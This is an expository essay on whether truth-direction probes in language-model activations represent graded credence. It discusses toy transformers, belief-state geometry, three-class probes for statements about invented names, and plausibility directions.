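The true pair cancels completely, so its squared length is 0. The false pair leaves four different coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1, so its squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. For other coefficients, the squared length for a true pair is (α₁ − α₂)² + (β₁ − β₂)², which is always 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ less than for a false pair.

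### How normalisation turns length into position

At this point the activation contains information about whether the pair is true, but a linear probe cannot extract it. For example, the pairs "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" are true, while "France Rome" and "Italy Paris" are false. Before normalisation, each activation is the sum of a contribution from the subject and one from the attribute. The two true activations therefore have the same sum as the two false ones, since each sum includes both countries and both capitals once. Any linear probe gives the two sets the same total score, so it cannot place both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

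Normalisation solves this problem. At the attribute, the activation consists of the attribute's own input coordinate, a marker for the second position in the text, and the comparison vector, halved because the model averages over two tokens. In the simplest case, where the remaining positional terms cancel, the activation's squared length is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for a true pair and 1 + 1 + 4/4 = 3 for a false one. The paper's appendix omits the factor of one half at this step, which would give 6 instead of 3, but its argument still holds.

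Before normalisation, the position marker's coordinate equals 1 for every pair, so it carries no information about truth. Normalisation divides the vector by its length, which changes the coordinate to 1/√2 = 0.71 for a true pair and 1/√3 = 0.58 for a false one. This coordinate is then the truth direction, and a probe on it alone, with a threshold of 0.64, separates all true pairs from all false ones.

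The same cancellation improves the next prediction. When the model reaches the second subject, it averages over three tokens, so the comparison vector has a weight of one third. In the same simple case, after "France Paris Spain", the output coordinate is 0.27 for Madrid and 0 for every other attribute, so Madrid is clearly the most probable. After "France Rome Spain", Madrid's coordinate falls to 0.24, and Paris is also at 0.24 because nothing has cancelled it, so the model gives the two equal probability.

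Ravfogel and colleagues prove that these effects hold whenever W has this structure. The correct second attribute scores higher than all others after a true pair and ties for the highest score after a false one, provided that the second subject is neither the first subject nor the one to which the false attribute belongs. No linear probe can separate true from false pairs at the attribute without normalisation, but one can with it if 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ is not zero. They also show that, in a version of the model without position markers, three large gradient steps of training from an all-zero W produce this structure, up to errors that shrink as the number of subjects grows.

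### What trained models do

In a less constrained experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues also trained the embeddings and attention of a one-layer model, using 512 subjects, 512 attributes and texts that were true 99% of the time. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts, and it predicted the memorised attribute with near certainty even after a false pair. A linear probe began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, and the change was abrupt. At around the same time, the model began to rely less on the memorised attribute after a false pair.

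As the theory predicts, the probe succeeded only after normalisation. Before that, it did no better than always guessing the more common label. A version of the cancellation also arose in the learned embeddings. Along the direction in which they varied most, a subject and its correct attribute were on opposite sides of zero, so the average of a true pair was close to the origin.

Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases. Ravfogel and colleagues took simple claims from the CounterFact dataset, such as which language a person speaks, and joined them in pairs that were both true or both false. By the end of training, the last layer separated true claims from false ones almost perfectly.

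They also tested Llama-3-8B, which was trained on ordinary text. Putting two false sentences before a claim, instead of two true ones, made the correct completion 4.55 times less probable. Shifting the activations from the false average towards the true one tended to raise that probability again, even with the false sentences in the prompt. The effect of the false sentences fits the co-occurrence hypothesis, but a general tendency to continue the prompt's pattern would also produce it.

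The evidence that large models use this mechanism is weak. Ravfogel and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B through training, using prompts in which the context before the last statement was either all true or all false. After 3,000 steps, the model completed 24% of the facts correctly and a probe for the truth of the context had an AUROC of 0.59. By the end, the figures were 88% and 0.83. The truth signal grew alongside memorisation instead of appearing abruptly after it. It also built up gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no sign that normalisation created it. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, likewise found in six models that correct and incorrect answers moved activations by nearly equal distances on average, but in different directions.

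The toy model is therefore best treated as proof that a truth direction can arise from comparing a memory with a text. Larger models may make a similar comparison but probably turn it into a direction in another way.

### Whether this computation allows a middle

In the toy world, a model never needs an intermediate value. Suppose there are 512 attributes and half the texts are true. In a false text, a randomly chosen attribute matches the correct one once in 512 times, so after a match the probability that the text is true is

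0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/512) = 512/513 ≈ 0.998.

After a mismatch, the probability is exactly 0. A shorter list of attributes would lower the probability after a match, to 2/3 with only two attributes, but the model would still have just two values to represent. The positions also take only two values. With all coefficients equal to 1, every true pair is at 0.71 and every false pair is at 0.58, which fits the two-cluster hypothesis exactly.

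The absence of a middle comes from the data, however, and a small change to the model's memory is enough to create one. The following illustration goes beyond anything in Ravfogel and colleagues' paper. Suppose that the model has stored two possible attributes for a subject, perhaps because its training texts disagreed, with a share p for attribute a and 1 − p for attribute b. The subject then contributes p u_a + (1 − p) u_b to the output coordinates, instead of a single attribute at full strength. If the text gives attribute a, which subtracts u_a, the attribute part of the comparison becomes

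p u_a + (1 − p) u_b − u_a = (1 − p)(u_b − u_a)

which has squared length 2(1 − p)². This is 0 when the model has stored only the attribute in the text and 2 when it has stored only the other one, and it varies smoothly in between. Assume for simplicity that the subject part still cancels. Half of the comparison vector enters the activation, so the marker's coordinate after normalisation is 1/√(2 + (1 − p)²/2).

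| Share p stored for the attribute in the text | Squared length of the attribute part | Marker's coordinate after normalisation | Distance covered from p = 0 to p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.632 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.645 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.686 | 72% |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.706 | 99% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.707 | 100% |

Position is now graded, and a larger share always puts the statement farther towards the true end. But position is a poor measure of credence. An evenly split attribute lies 72% of the way to the true end, and any share above about 0.32 falls on the true side of the midpoint. A probe with its threshold there would therefore classify two incompatible, evenly split attributes as both true. The scale also compresses strong beliefs. Going from 0.9 to 1 covers only 1% of the distance, whereas a log-odds code would spread those values far apart. If a real model worked like this,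 position would preserve only the order of credences, and the midpoint would not mean even odds.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) suggests that a model trained on contradictory data can retain both versions. Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. He then compared the probability the models gave the correct solution with the total probability they gave all the incorrect solutions his error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

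When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59% in the 86-million-parameter model. When all the errors of a given type followed one consistent false rule, its share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across four model sizes. It fell below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. In both conditions, the 86-million-parameter model assigned substantial probability to both the correct and the false solutions.

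Krestnikov measured only outputs, so we don't know whether these problems would fall in the middle of a truth direction. Divided outputs also don't imply that the stored weights equal p and 1 − p. A transformer's last step converts output coordinates to probabilities exponentially, so the coordinates for two attributes with predicted probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 must differ by an amount proportional to log(0.7/0.3). The model might therefore store something closer to log odds, which would change the spacing in the table. A direct test would be to retrain the toy model with subjects whose attribute varies between texts in known proportions, then measure where each pair falls on the truth direction.

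### Activations that hold whole probability distributions

There is much stronger evidence that transformers can represent degrees of belief in linear form when the data call for them. It comes from the hidden Markov models described earlier. An observer's belief state is the list η of its probabilities for the hidden states. Let T⁽ˢ⁾ be a matrix whose entries give the probability of emitting symbol s while moving from one hidden state to another. After seeing s, Bayes's theorem gives the new belief state

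η′ = η T⁽ˢ⁾ / (η T⁽ˢ⁾ 1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so that the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Repeated updating can produce a very large number of different belief states, many of them far from certainty.

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, one such process had three hidden states, so its belief states fit on a triangle whose corners represent certainty. A linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to this triangle, fitted on 20% of the inputs, worked about as well on the other 80%. A map fitted after the belief states were shuffled among the inputs sent everything to the triangle's centre, which indicates that the original fit wasn't an artefact of having so many dimensions. The pattern was present both before and after the final normalisation, whereas the toy truth direction exists only after normalisation.

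A second process emitted two random bits followed by a third bit that depended on them. It has 36 belief states, several of which imply the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95) better than they matched differences in the next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). The transformer thus kept distinctions that did not affect its next prediction but would affect later ones. For this process, though, no single layer contained the full pattern, and the researchers recovered it only by combining activations from all layers. A probe at one layer could similarly miss a graded belief.

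A later paper, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), reports the same linear geometry in both transformers and recurrent networks, an older architecture. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports it for processes in which two agents respond to each other, with a separate belief state for each agent. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that contexts that lead to nearby belief states must also lead to similar predictions, so graded positions make sense in this setting.

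Training brings the representation close to the correct probabilities, but some error remains. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers for 10 million steps each and found that the error in the decoded beliefs kept falling smoothly. In a single run of 100 million steps, the error eventually rose again and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was converging to an approximation, since a transformer of finite size cannot compute the exact probabilities.

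Large language models also use graded beliefs of this kind. In six ordinary models given sequences from 40 processes, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* reports R² values between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers changed the activations at the last ten tokens to match a different belief state, the models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new state, particularly when the change was in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief state did not move them towards that target. Part of the effect may come from the next-symbol probabilities, which are a linear function of the belief state. The experiment still shows that a model can respond to where an activation lies within a continuous range, not only to which side of a boundary it is on.

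### What the architecture permits and the data encourage

The two lines of research are connected because the truth of a text in the toy world is a hidden state. An ideal observer starts with probability ρ that the text is true and updates it after the first pair. The updated probability can take only two values, 0 and almost 1, because the generator makes false texts entirely random and there is only one correct attribute to remember. Predicting the hidden Markov processes requires many intermediate beliefs, and transformers trained on them develop a graded representation. The architecture therefore does not force a truth direction to have only two clusters, and whether the direction has degrees depends largely on whether they help with prediction.

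Representing degrees is more useful for predicting ordinary text than for predicting text from the toy world, because ordinary sources contradict one another and writers often hedge. In Li and colleagues' dataset, 4,414 events are possible or possibly did not happen, compared with 2,330 that certainly did not, but Ravfogel and colleagues set the uncertain cases aside. Because denials cluster only weakly, a single one should also shift a reader's expectations only slightly. But much of what a model memorises resembles the toy world, because texts agree almost unanimously about facts such as the capital of France. A truth direction fitted to such facts may separate true from false sharply, even if the same model represents disputed claims by degrees.

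Position along a truth direction could also encode the writer's estimated reliability rather than confidence in the claim. Suppose that half of all documents come from careful writers, who are right 90% of the time, and half from careless ones, who are right 50% of the time. After one correct statement, the probability that the writer is careful is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. After two, it is 0.76, whereas after a single mistake it is 0.17. A model that tracked this probability would predict the rest of the document better, so training would favour a graded representation of it. If the truth direction encoded that probability, "Paris is the capital of France" could have an intermediate position even if the model had full confidence in the fact.

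The co-occurrence hypothesis makes this possibility hard to dismiss, since it holds that truth directions arise because they help predict what a writer will say next. The probe on Pythia-6.9B was trained to detect whether the preceding context was true. To test whether a graded position reflects credence in a claim, researchers need to vary the evidence for that claim while keeping the reliability of the surrounding text constant.

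## Statements about things the model has never encountered

One way to control the evidence for a claim is to remove it by inventing the claim's subject. No text describes the city of Staakess, so a model cannot have learned where it is. The right credence for "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is less obvious. A random pairing of city and country is very unlikely to be right, which suggests a credence near 0. But sentences about where a city is located are usually correct, so a reader who trusts the text might put the credence well above 0.5.

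If position along the truth direction encodes graded confidence, a claim and its negation should fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, unless the model assigns the claim a probability of 0.5.

### Claims built from invented names

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on claims about invented cities and countries. To invent city names, they broke real names into three-letter groups, counted how often each group followed another, and sampled new sequences with the same frequencies. They generated 500 names and removed any that appeared in a geographical database. They then searched the web for the rest and removed any that differed from a real city's name by only one or two characters, which left 219. They made 138 country names in a similar way and paired cities with countries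 at random.

Other statements are about invented drugs and diseases ("Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia") or invented nouns ("Kharter is not a synonym of a greging"). The three datasets combine statements about invented things with true and false statements about real ones, and contain 7,252 statements about cities, 6,903 about medicines and 8,500 about word meanings. About half the statements of each type contain "not".

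Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad label the invented statements "neither". By their definition, a statement is neither true nor false for a model if the model's support for it and for its negation both fall below a threshold. If support were credence and both thresholds were 0.9, every statement with a credence between 0.1 and 0.9 would count as neither, including one about a coin flip. But a statement about Staakess with a credence of 0.01 would count as false. The invented statements fit the definition only if support for a statement and for its negation can both be low, but credences in the two must sum to 1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that support can be low for both, and list the assumption that the two must sum to 1 among the mistakes of earlier work.

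### Where true/false probes put them

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained some of their probes only on true and false statements. To let these probes abstain, they added conformal prediction, which sets aside labelled statements for calibration and finds a distance q such that 90% of them lie farther than q from the probe's boundary, on their correct side. A new statement farther than q from the boundary counts as true or false, depending on its side. In the band between, the probe abstains, and the study counts the statement as neither. (If the probe gets more than 10% of the calibration statements wrong, the band is instead the region where both labels remain acceptable.) Invented statements that gathered at the midpoint would therefore fall in the band.

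Most of them did not. The table shows where two probes put the invented city statements in four of the models. One is a difference-of-means probe, corrected for the spread of the activations. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler designed the other, which combines a truth direction with a direction for whether the statement contains "not".

| Model | Difference-of-means probe | Probe with truth and negation directions |
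|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7% true, 27% in the band, 66% false | 0% true, 0% in the band, 100% false |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat version | 79% true, 2% in the band, 19% false | 98% true, 1% in the band, 2% false |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% true, 17% in the band, 17% false | 2% true, 1% in the band, 98% false |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat version | 38% true, 3% in the band, 59% false | 39% true, 7% in the band, 54% false |

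Chat training moved most of the invented statements from the false side to the true side in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3-8B, changing the probe alone reversed the result. Each probe is applied to the layer where it works best, so the two may capture different stages of the computation. Both separate known truths from known falsehoods well, but they can't both be measuring a single credence in the invented statements, since that credence would have to be both high and low.

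In the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the probe with two directions put 98% of the invented statements on the true side. Half of these statements contain "not", so the probe must have classified at least 96% of the affirmative statements and at least 96% of the negated ones as true. These positions cannot be credences in a claim and its negation. The opposite pattern in the base version is easier to defend, because someone who doubts that Staakess exists could reject both "it is in Marbate" and "it is not in Marbate", while no similar reason would justify accepting both.

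A nearly even split is ambiguous. On word meanings, a third true/false probe put 48% of the invented statements for Qwen2.5-14B on the true side and 49% on the false side. This split is consistent with credence if the statements on the true side are the negated ones, but it could also come from scatter across the boundary. The published counts cannot distinguish these explanations because they do not separate affirmative from negated statements.

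The counts are better evidence of which side of the midpoint the invented statements fall on than of how far from it they lie. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe the misclassifications as confident, but a statement only has to leave the band to count as true or false, and the band can be narrow. In Gemma-2-9B, the difference-of-means probe put about 2% of the known statements beyond the band on the wrong side. If the known statements form two bell curves of equal spread, the band extends only about a quarter of the way from the midpoint to either group's average. If the invented statements also follow a bell curve, their average lies about 40% of the way from the midpoint to the false average, which is off-centre but short of the middle of the false cluster. For the chat version, the same calculation gives a band that reaches less than a tenth of the way to either average, so a statement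 labelled "true" could still lie close to the midpoint.

A true/false probe can also give extreme scores when there is no claim to assess. In Llama-3-8B, the difference-of-means probe assigned true/false labels to words such as "city" and "of" before the statement had named a country. In one example, a false claim followed by a question, the probe gave a score of 0.39 (false) at the claim's full stop and 0.95 (true) at the final question mark. A position far from the midpoint therefore does not by itself show that the model has evaluated anything.

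When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad prompted models with each statement and a list of possible verdicts, some models distinguished invented names from real ones. The chat version of Qwen2.5-14B chose a "neither" option for 71% of the invented city statements and for almost none of the real ones. The model therefore had the information needed to separate the two kinds of statement, yet the difference-of-means probe put only 3% of the invented ones in the band. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, chose "neither" for only 27% of the invented statements and "false" for most of the rest.

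### A probe with a third class

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose an alternative that learns from all three kinds of statement. It begins with three probes, each of which distinguishes one label (true, false or neither) from the other two. These probes use the activations of every token in the statement, not only the last as most truth probes do, because the signal may be strongest before the last token.

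To train the "is true" probe, the method first fits a linear classifier that separates true statements from the rest, assuming that at least one token in each true statement carries the signal. The classifier then scores every token in the true statements. The highest-scoring tokens become positive examples if they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens become negative examples. A support vector machine trained on these examples is the finished "is true" probe. The other two probes are trained the same way.

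A last step combines the three outputs. It rescales each one to a value z, with a slope and offset fitted to the data, and computes

p(true) = exp(z_true) / [exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither)]

and likewise for the other labels, so the three probabilities sum to 1. Conformal prediction then decides which labels remain plausible, and the probe abstains unless there is exactly one.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification, about 0 for guessing and −1 if every answer is reversed. The scores below are the three-class probe's averages over the 16 models, without abstentions.

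| Training statements | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.963 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Medicines | 0.818 | 0.790 | 0.698 |
| Word meanings | 0.896 | 0.723 | 0.868 |

For comparison, the difference-of-means probe with abstentions scored between 0.60 and 0.80 on cities, depending on the model. Part of that gap is expected because that probe was trained without invented statements. The transfer between topics is more informative, because a probe that had only memorised features of city names would fail on medicines.

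The three-class probe was best at recognising invented statements, labelling between 94% and 100% of them correctly in every combination of model and dataset, even where it separated true from false statements poorly. In the chat version of Gemma-7B, it correctly labelled 94% of the invented medical statements but only 58% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones. Whatever distinguishes the invented statements can therefore be much easier to detect than truth.

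### What two non-opposite directions show

In all three datasets, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the cosine of the angle between the "is true" and "is false" directions was less negative than −1, the value expected if truth and falsehood were two ends of one axis and nothing else mattered. The cosines were closest to −1 for an ordinary three-class support vector machine that reads only the last token, and farther from it for their own probe.

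They also computed the effective rank of the two directions, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively occupies and can be fractional. It is 1 for two vectors on the same line and 2 for perpendicular vectors of equal length. The average was 1.93 for their probe and 1.73 for the support vector machine. These figures correspond to cosines of about −0.5 and −0.8, or angles of roughly 120 and 145 degrees, assuming vectors of equal length and the usual definition of effective rank (the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values).

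These figures count against a single axis as a complete description of the three kinds of statement. They do not show that true and false statements fail to share an axis, because the way the probes are trained can produce the same angles. Suppose the average true statement is at 1 and the average false statement at −1 on a straight line, and the average invented statement is at a height h directly above the midpoint. Let each direction run from the average of the other two groups to its own group. The "is true" direction is then (1.5, −h/2), the "is false" direction is (−1.5, −h/2), and the cosine between them is

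(h² − 9) / (h² + 9)

The cosine between the two probe directions is −1 when h = 0, −0.8 when h = 1, and −0.5 when h = 1.73, where the three averages form an equilateral triangle. True and false statements separate along the same straight line in every case. The two directions stop being exact opposites only because each probe must also exclude the invented statements.

Training on individual tokens adds to the effect. In the three-class probe, both directions must also exclude tokens such as "the" and "city", which gives them a shared component that could represent "a claim has just been completed". This may be why they are less opposed than the support vector machine's directions. The results are therefore compatible with a model that has a graded truth axis and stores information about unknown names mainly in another direction.

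### Missing evidence or unusual names

The third class could represent something other than a lack of evidence. A probe can learn a third class from any group of statements with a consistent distinguishing feature. For example, a probe trained on true statements, false statements and statements in capital letters would probably recognise all three on new examples, but that wouldn't make capitalisation a third truth value. High accuracy on held-out statements shows that the model's activations distinguish invented statements from real ones, but not what that distinction is based on.

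The names themselves could explain the separation. In the medical dataset, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept real drugs and diseases only if their names occur in common collections of text, and screened the invented names to make sure they named nothing real. A direction that tracked how often a name appears in text would separate the two groups without representing evidence. Transfer between datasets doesn't rule this out, because all the invented names came from the same kind of letter-sequence generator. The model might also represent a name as unfamiliar, which is closer to representing ignorance but still differs from assessing the claim.

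To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need claims in which the familiarity of the names and the evidence for the claim come apart.

| Statement | If "neither" means missing evidence | If "neither" means an unfamiliar name |
|---|---|---|
| "Staakess is located in Marbate" | Neither | Neither |
| "Lyon has an even number of streetlights" | Neither | True or false |
| "Staakess is located in Marbate", after a text that says so | True | Neither |

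The datasets contain no statements like the streetlight example, which uses a familiar name but leaves the model without evidence, or like the example with the text, which provides evidence for a statement about an unfamiliar name. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe their invented statements as stand-ins that need further validation, and suggest using events that happened after a model was trained. Statements about such events would be a better test because they would often involve familiar people and places.

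### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions

Statements about fictional places can also be familiar to a model without being literally true. One example is "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". A model has probably read about this cartoon town many times. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared such statements with claims about invented names in 21 models. They added 700 statements about fictional places, 804 about fictional medicines and 2,448 about fictional words to the existing true, false and invented ones. They also generated a second set of invented names with the letter patterns of the fictional ones, so that spelling alone would not explain any difference.

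Their method, P-StaT, measures how much the set of statements a model accepts as true changes when some "neither" statements count as true. In one version, they trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all others. They then moved either the fictional or the invented statements into the "true" group, retrained the probe and applied it to the same held-out true statements. The retraction rate is the share of the true statements accepted by the original probe that the retrained probe rejected. If the original probe accepted 300 true statements and the retrained probe rejected 60 of them, the rate would be 20%.

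In the other version, the researchers wrote a prompt with 100 fictional or invented statements followed by a true one, and asked the model whether that last statement was true, false or neither. They compared the answers with those the model gave without the extra text. As a control, they used 100 true statements about other topics instead.

The invented statements generally disturbed the models' judgements more than the fictional ones did, especially in the prompting version, where retraction rates often exceeded 50%. Dies and colleagues examined letter patterns, next-token probabilities and distances between activations, and concluded that such low-level differences could not fully explain the result. The retracted statements were often ambiguous or involved technical terms or obscure concepts.

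This shows that statements which are all "neither" in the real world do not behave alike, and a single label hides this difference. Moving invented statements into the "true" class affected the probe differently from moving fictional ones, which suggests that the two groups occupy different regions of activation space. But the retraction rate does not measure where either group lies on the original truth direction, because retraining creates a new boundary and usually a new direction. In the prompting version, a hundred claims about unknown places may make the model treat the whole text as unreliable, without lowering its credence in the particular fact.

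### Reading the three classes as degrees of belief

In their 2026 work on graded belief stability, Dies and colleagues used the same datasets and the same kind of three-class probe, but interpreted its output more strongly. For each statement, the probe returns three probabilities, π_T for true, π_F for false and π_N for neither. They count the statement as believed if π_T is the largest, disbelieved if π_F is, and suspended belief if π_N is. For each model and topic, the threshold t for belief is the lowest π_T among the believed statements. With three classes, t can be as low as about a third.

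The stability of a belief P is the share of other claims x for which the probability of P given x stays above a threshold t. Only claims that the model believes or suspends judgement on are counted. To estimate this probability, the researchers applied a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P". The average stability in a typical model was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines. For medicines, this means that about three in ten added claims pushed a typical belief below the threshold.

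Two randomly chosen claims in these datasets are rarely related. Whether a drug treats insomnia usually has no bearing on whether another drug treats tumours. Under the logic that Dies and colleagues adopted, "Given x, P" is neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise has the same status as P. If P and x are unrelated, the probability that the conditional is true is therefore

π_T(P) × [1 − π_F(x)]

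and the belief survives if this exceeds t. Since each belief faces essentially the same set of other claims, its stability would depend only on π_T(P). A flexible curve that predicts stability from π_T(P) should then explain nearly all the variation.

The researchers fitted such curves and tested them on beliefs they had not used for fitting. The median R² across models was 0.46 for cities, 0.39 for medicines and 0.47 for word meanings, so more than half of the variation remained unexplained. Some of this unexplained variation is systematic, since a belief shared by two models tended to be unusually stable or unusually unstable in both. The correlations were positive for 99.0% of model pairs, but their medians were modest, between 0.23 and 0.31.

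Models may organise their beliefs in similar ways, so that some beliefs are better supported by the rest than others with the same π_T. Alternatively, all the models may process some sentences differently when "Given x" comes first, for example because a drug has a confusing name. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that shared features of the statements or the measurement could produce the correlations.

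The coherence test has a similar limitation. The probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" typically needed only small adjustments to become mutually consistent. But the probe for conditionals was trained on labels that follow the same logic, so it could produce coherent probabilities just by reproducing those labels.

In the behavioural test, the less stable beliefs usually shifted more when a user challenged them, a result that is harder to attribute to the labels. It also shows that two beliefs with similar π_T can differ in how easily the model gives them up, so π_T does not capture everything people ordinarily mean by confidence.

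### Ignorance and even odds

Even an ideal reasoner's credence has the same limitation, because it doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. If one coin has been thoroughly tested and found to be fair, and another coin's bias is completely unknown, the sensible credence that the next flip will land heads is 0.5 for both. After ten heads in a row, the credence for the fair coin should stay at 0.5, but the credence for the unknown coin should rise to 11/12, or about 0.92, if every bias was equally likely at the start. The difference in evidence shows only in how the credences respond to new information.

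As with the unknown coin, a reader who knows nothing about the invented town of Staakess should change their opinion completely after one reliable sentence about it, though their initial credence need not be 0.5. A reliable sentence about a well-known capital should change almost nothing. A position along one axis cannot represent both how likely a claim is and how much evidence supports that estimate. A model could track the amount of evidence along another direction, and the "neither" direction may do this to some extent, unless it merely detects unfamiliar names.

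Invented statements do not fall at the midpoint, but this is weaker evidence against graded credence than it appears, because credence does not require them to be there. Some probes put claims and their negations on the same side of the midpoint, which is stronger evidence. Position therefore does not represent credence for those statements, models and probes, but it could still be graded for claims about things the model knows.

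A three-class probe could in principle separate ignorance from even odds. For the claim that a fair coin will land heads, it might assign probabilities of 0.5 to true, 0.5 to false and 0 to neither, and for the claim about Staakess, 0, 0 and 1. But the training statements in these studies were true, false or about invented things, and none had known even odds. The probe's output for a coin flip would therefore be an extrapolation, so testing the middle of the truth axis requires claims with known probabilities.

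## Claims of intermediate likelihood and partly true claims

A claim can have an intermediate credence or an intermediate degree of truth. "This die will land on four or less" warrants a credence of 2/3. "The Eiffel Tower is 325 metres tall" is nearly true, but anyone who knows the tower's height is 330 metres can be certain it is false. If position along a truth direction encodes credence, only the die claim should lie between the two ends.

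### Directions for plausible and implausible events

The most detailed measurements of intermediate cases concern how plausible an event is. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that separate four kinds of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (chilling it with snow), impossible (chilling it with fire) and inconceivable (chilling it with yesterday, which isn't the sort of thing that could chill anything).

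They started from pairs of closely matched sentences from different categories. For each sentence pair, they recorded the activations at the final full stop and subtracted one from the other. They averaged these differences to get a direction for each pair of categories, which gives six directions for the four categories. This is the difference-of-means method again, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. For each direction, they chose the layer that best ranked held-out pairs.

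They did this in 11 models of up to 13 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families, and tested the directions on three other datasets. A direction ranked a pair correctly if the more plausible sentence lay farther towards the plausible end. For comparison, they also ranked the sentences in each pair by the probability the model assigned to each whole sentence.

In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the directions did as well as or better than sentence probability for every pair of categories tested. Their advantage was clear for sentences designed to mislead. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is inconceivable but contains related words, whereas "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" is merely odd. The directions ranked such pairs reliably, while sentence probability systematically failed. Results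 for the smaller models were mixed.

Pairs can be ranked correctly even if the categories form separate clusters, as long as the clusters lie in the right order. Lepori and colleagues therefore also compared positions with the judgements of people, who do not always agree on a category. They fitted a logistic regression that used a sentence's positions along three directions (probable to improbable, improbable to impossible, and impossible to inconceivable) to predict what share of people would choose each category. For each sentence, they used a regression fitted to all the others. The table shows some results for Gemma-2-9B on a dataset in which adults judged whether events were possible.

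| "Someone is about to ..." | Share of people who said "possible" | Predicted share from projections | Predicted share from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

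The three sentences about staying awake differ by a single word. The predictions from projections fall from 0.94 to 0.67 to 0.25, while the predictions from sentence probability barely change. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, so the predictions from projections correspond to combined positions of 2.8, 0.7 and −1.1. The middle sentence is close to halfway between the other two.

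The pattern also held across three datasets of human judgements, where projections predicted people's responses, including how divided they were over a sentence, better than sentence probability did. People tended to disagree about the sentences that fell between the clusters. This is good evidence that a model can place individual sentences at meaningful intermediate positions.

The regression learned its three weights and offset from human responses, which therefore helped set the scale, so the result is not evidence that 0.67 is the model's credence. But with only four parameters to adjust, the regression could not have produced the ordering unless the positions already contained most of it.

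The human figure of 0.53 reflects a split between people who said "possible" and people who said "impossible", so it is not a credence either. A given person is very unlikely to stay awake for the next five days, so the credence that it will happen should be close to 0. The credence that it is possible should be close to 1, because people have stayed awake for longer. The figure is intermediate because staying awake for five days is a borderline case of the word "possible".

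The four categories do not lie along one axis either. Removing any one of the three directions made predictions significantly worse on the dataset that asked people to choose among all four categories. Removing one had no significant effect on the datasets with only two possible answers, including the one with the sleep examples.

Position along the probable–improbable direction also correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely the events were. That correlation covers sentences from all four categories, so four tight clusters in the right order could produce much of it. In two models, adding multiples of the directions to the activations made the generated text less probable. The impossible and inconceivable directions had a larger effect than the improbable one. The directions therefore influence what a model writes, but comparing them does not show how the effect of any one direction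 grows as larger multiples are added.

The most important caveat is that a claim's plausibility can differ from its truth. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is plausible but false, while a sheep, a duck and a rooster did once fly over Versailles in a balloon. Lepori and colleagues' sentences mostly describe what an unnamed person did or is about to do, so they have no known truth value. The results make a graded truth direction more credible by showing that plausibility, a related property, has degrees, but they do not measure a graded truth direction.

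### The chance of an event and the truth of a sentence about it

Testing a truth direction with known chances requires careful wording, because a sentence that mentions a chance can itself be certain. Suppose an urn contains 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, and someone is about to draw one at random.

| Statement | Sensible credence in the statement | Chance of the event it mentions |
|---|---|---|
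| "The ball will be red" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "There is a 70% chance that the ball will be red" | 1 | 0.7 |
| "There is a 40% chance that the ball will be red" | 0 | 0.7 |
| "The ball will probably be blue" | 0 | 0.3 |
| "The ball might be blue" | 1 | 0.3 |

Only the first statement should have an intermediate position on a credence axis. A probe score of 0.7 for the second would match the chance of the event but would be the wrong credence in the sentence.

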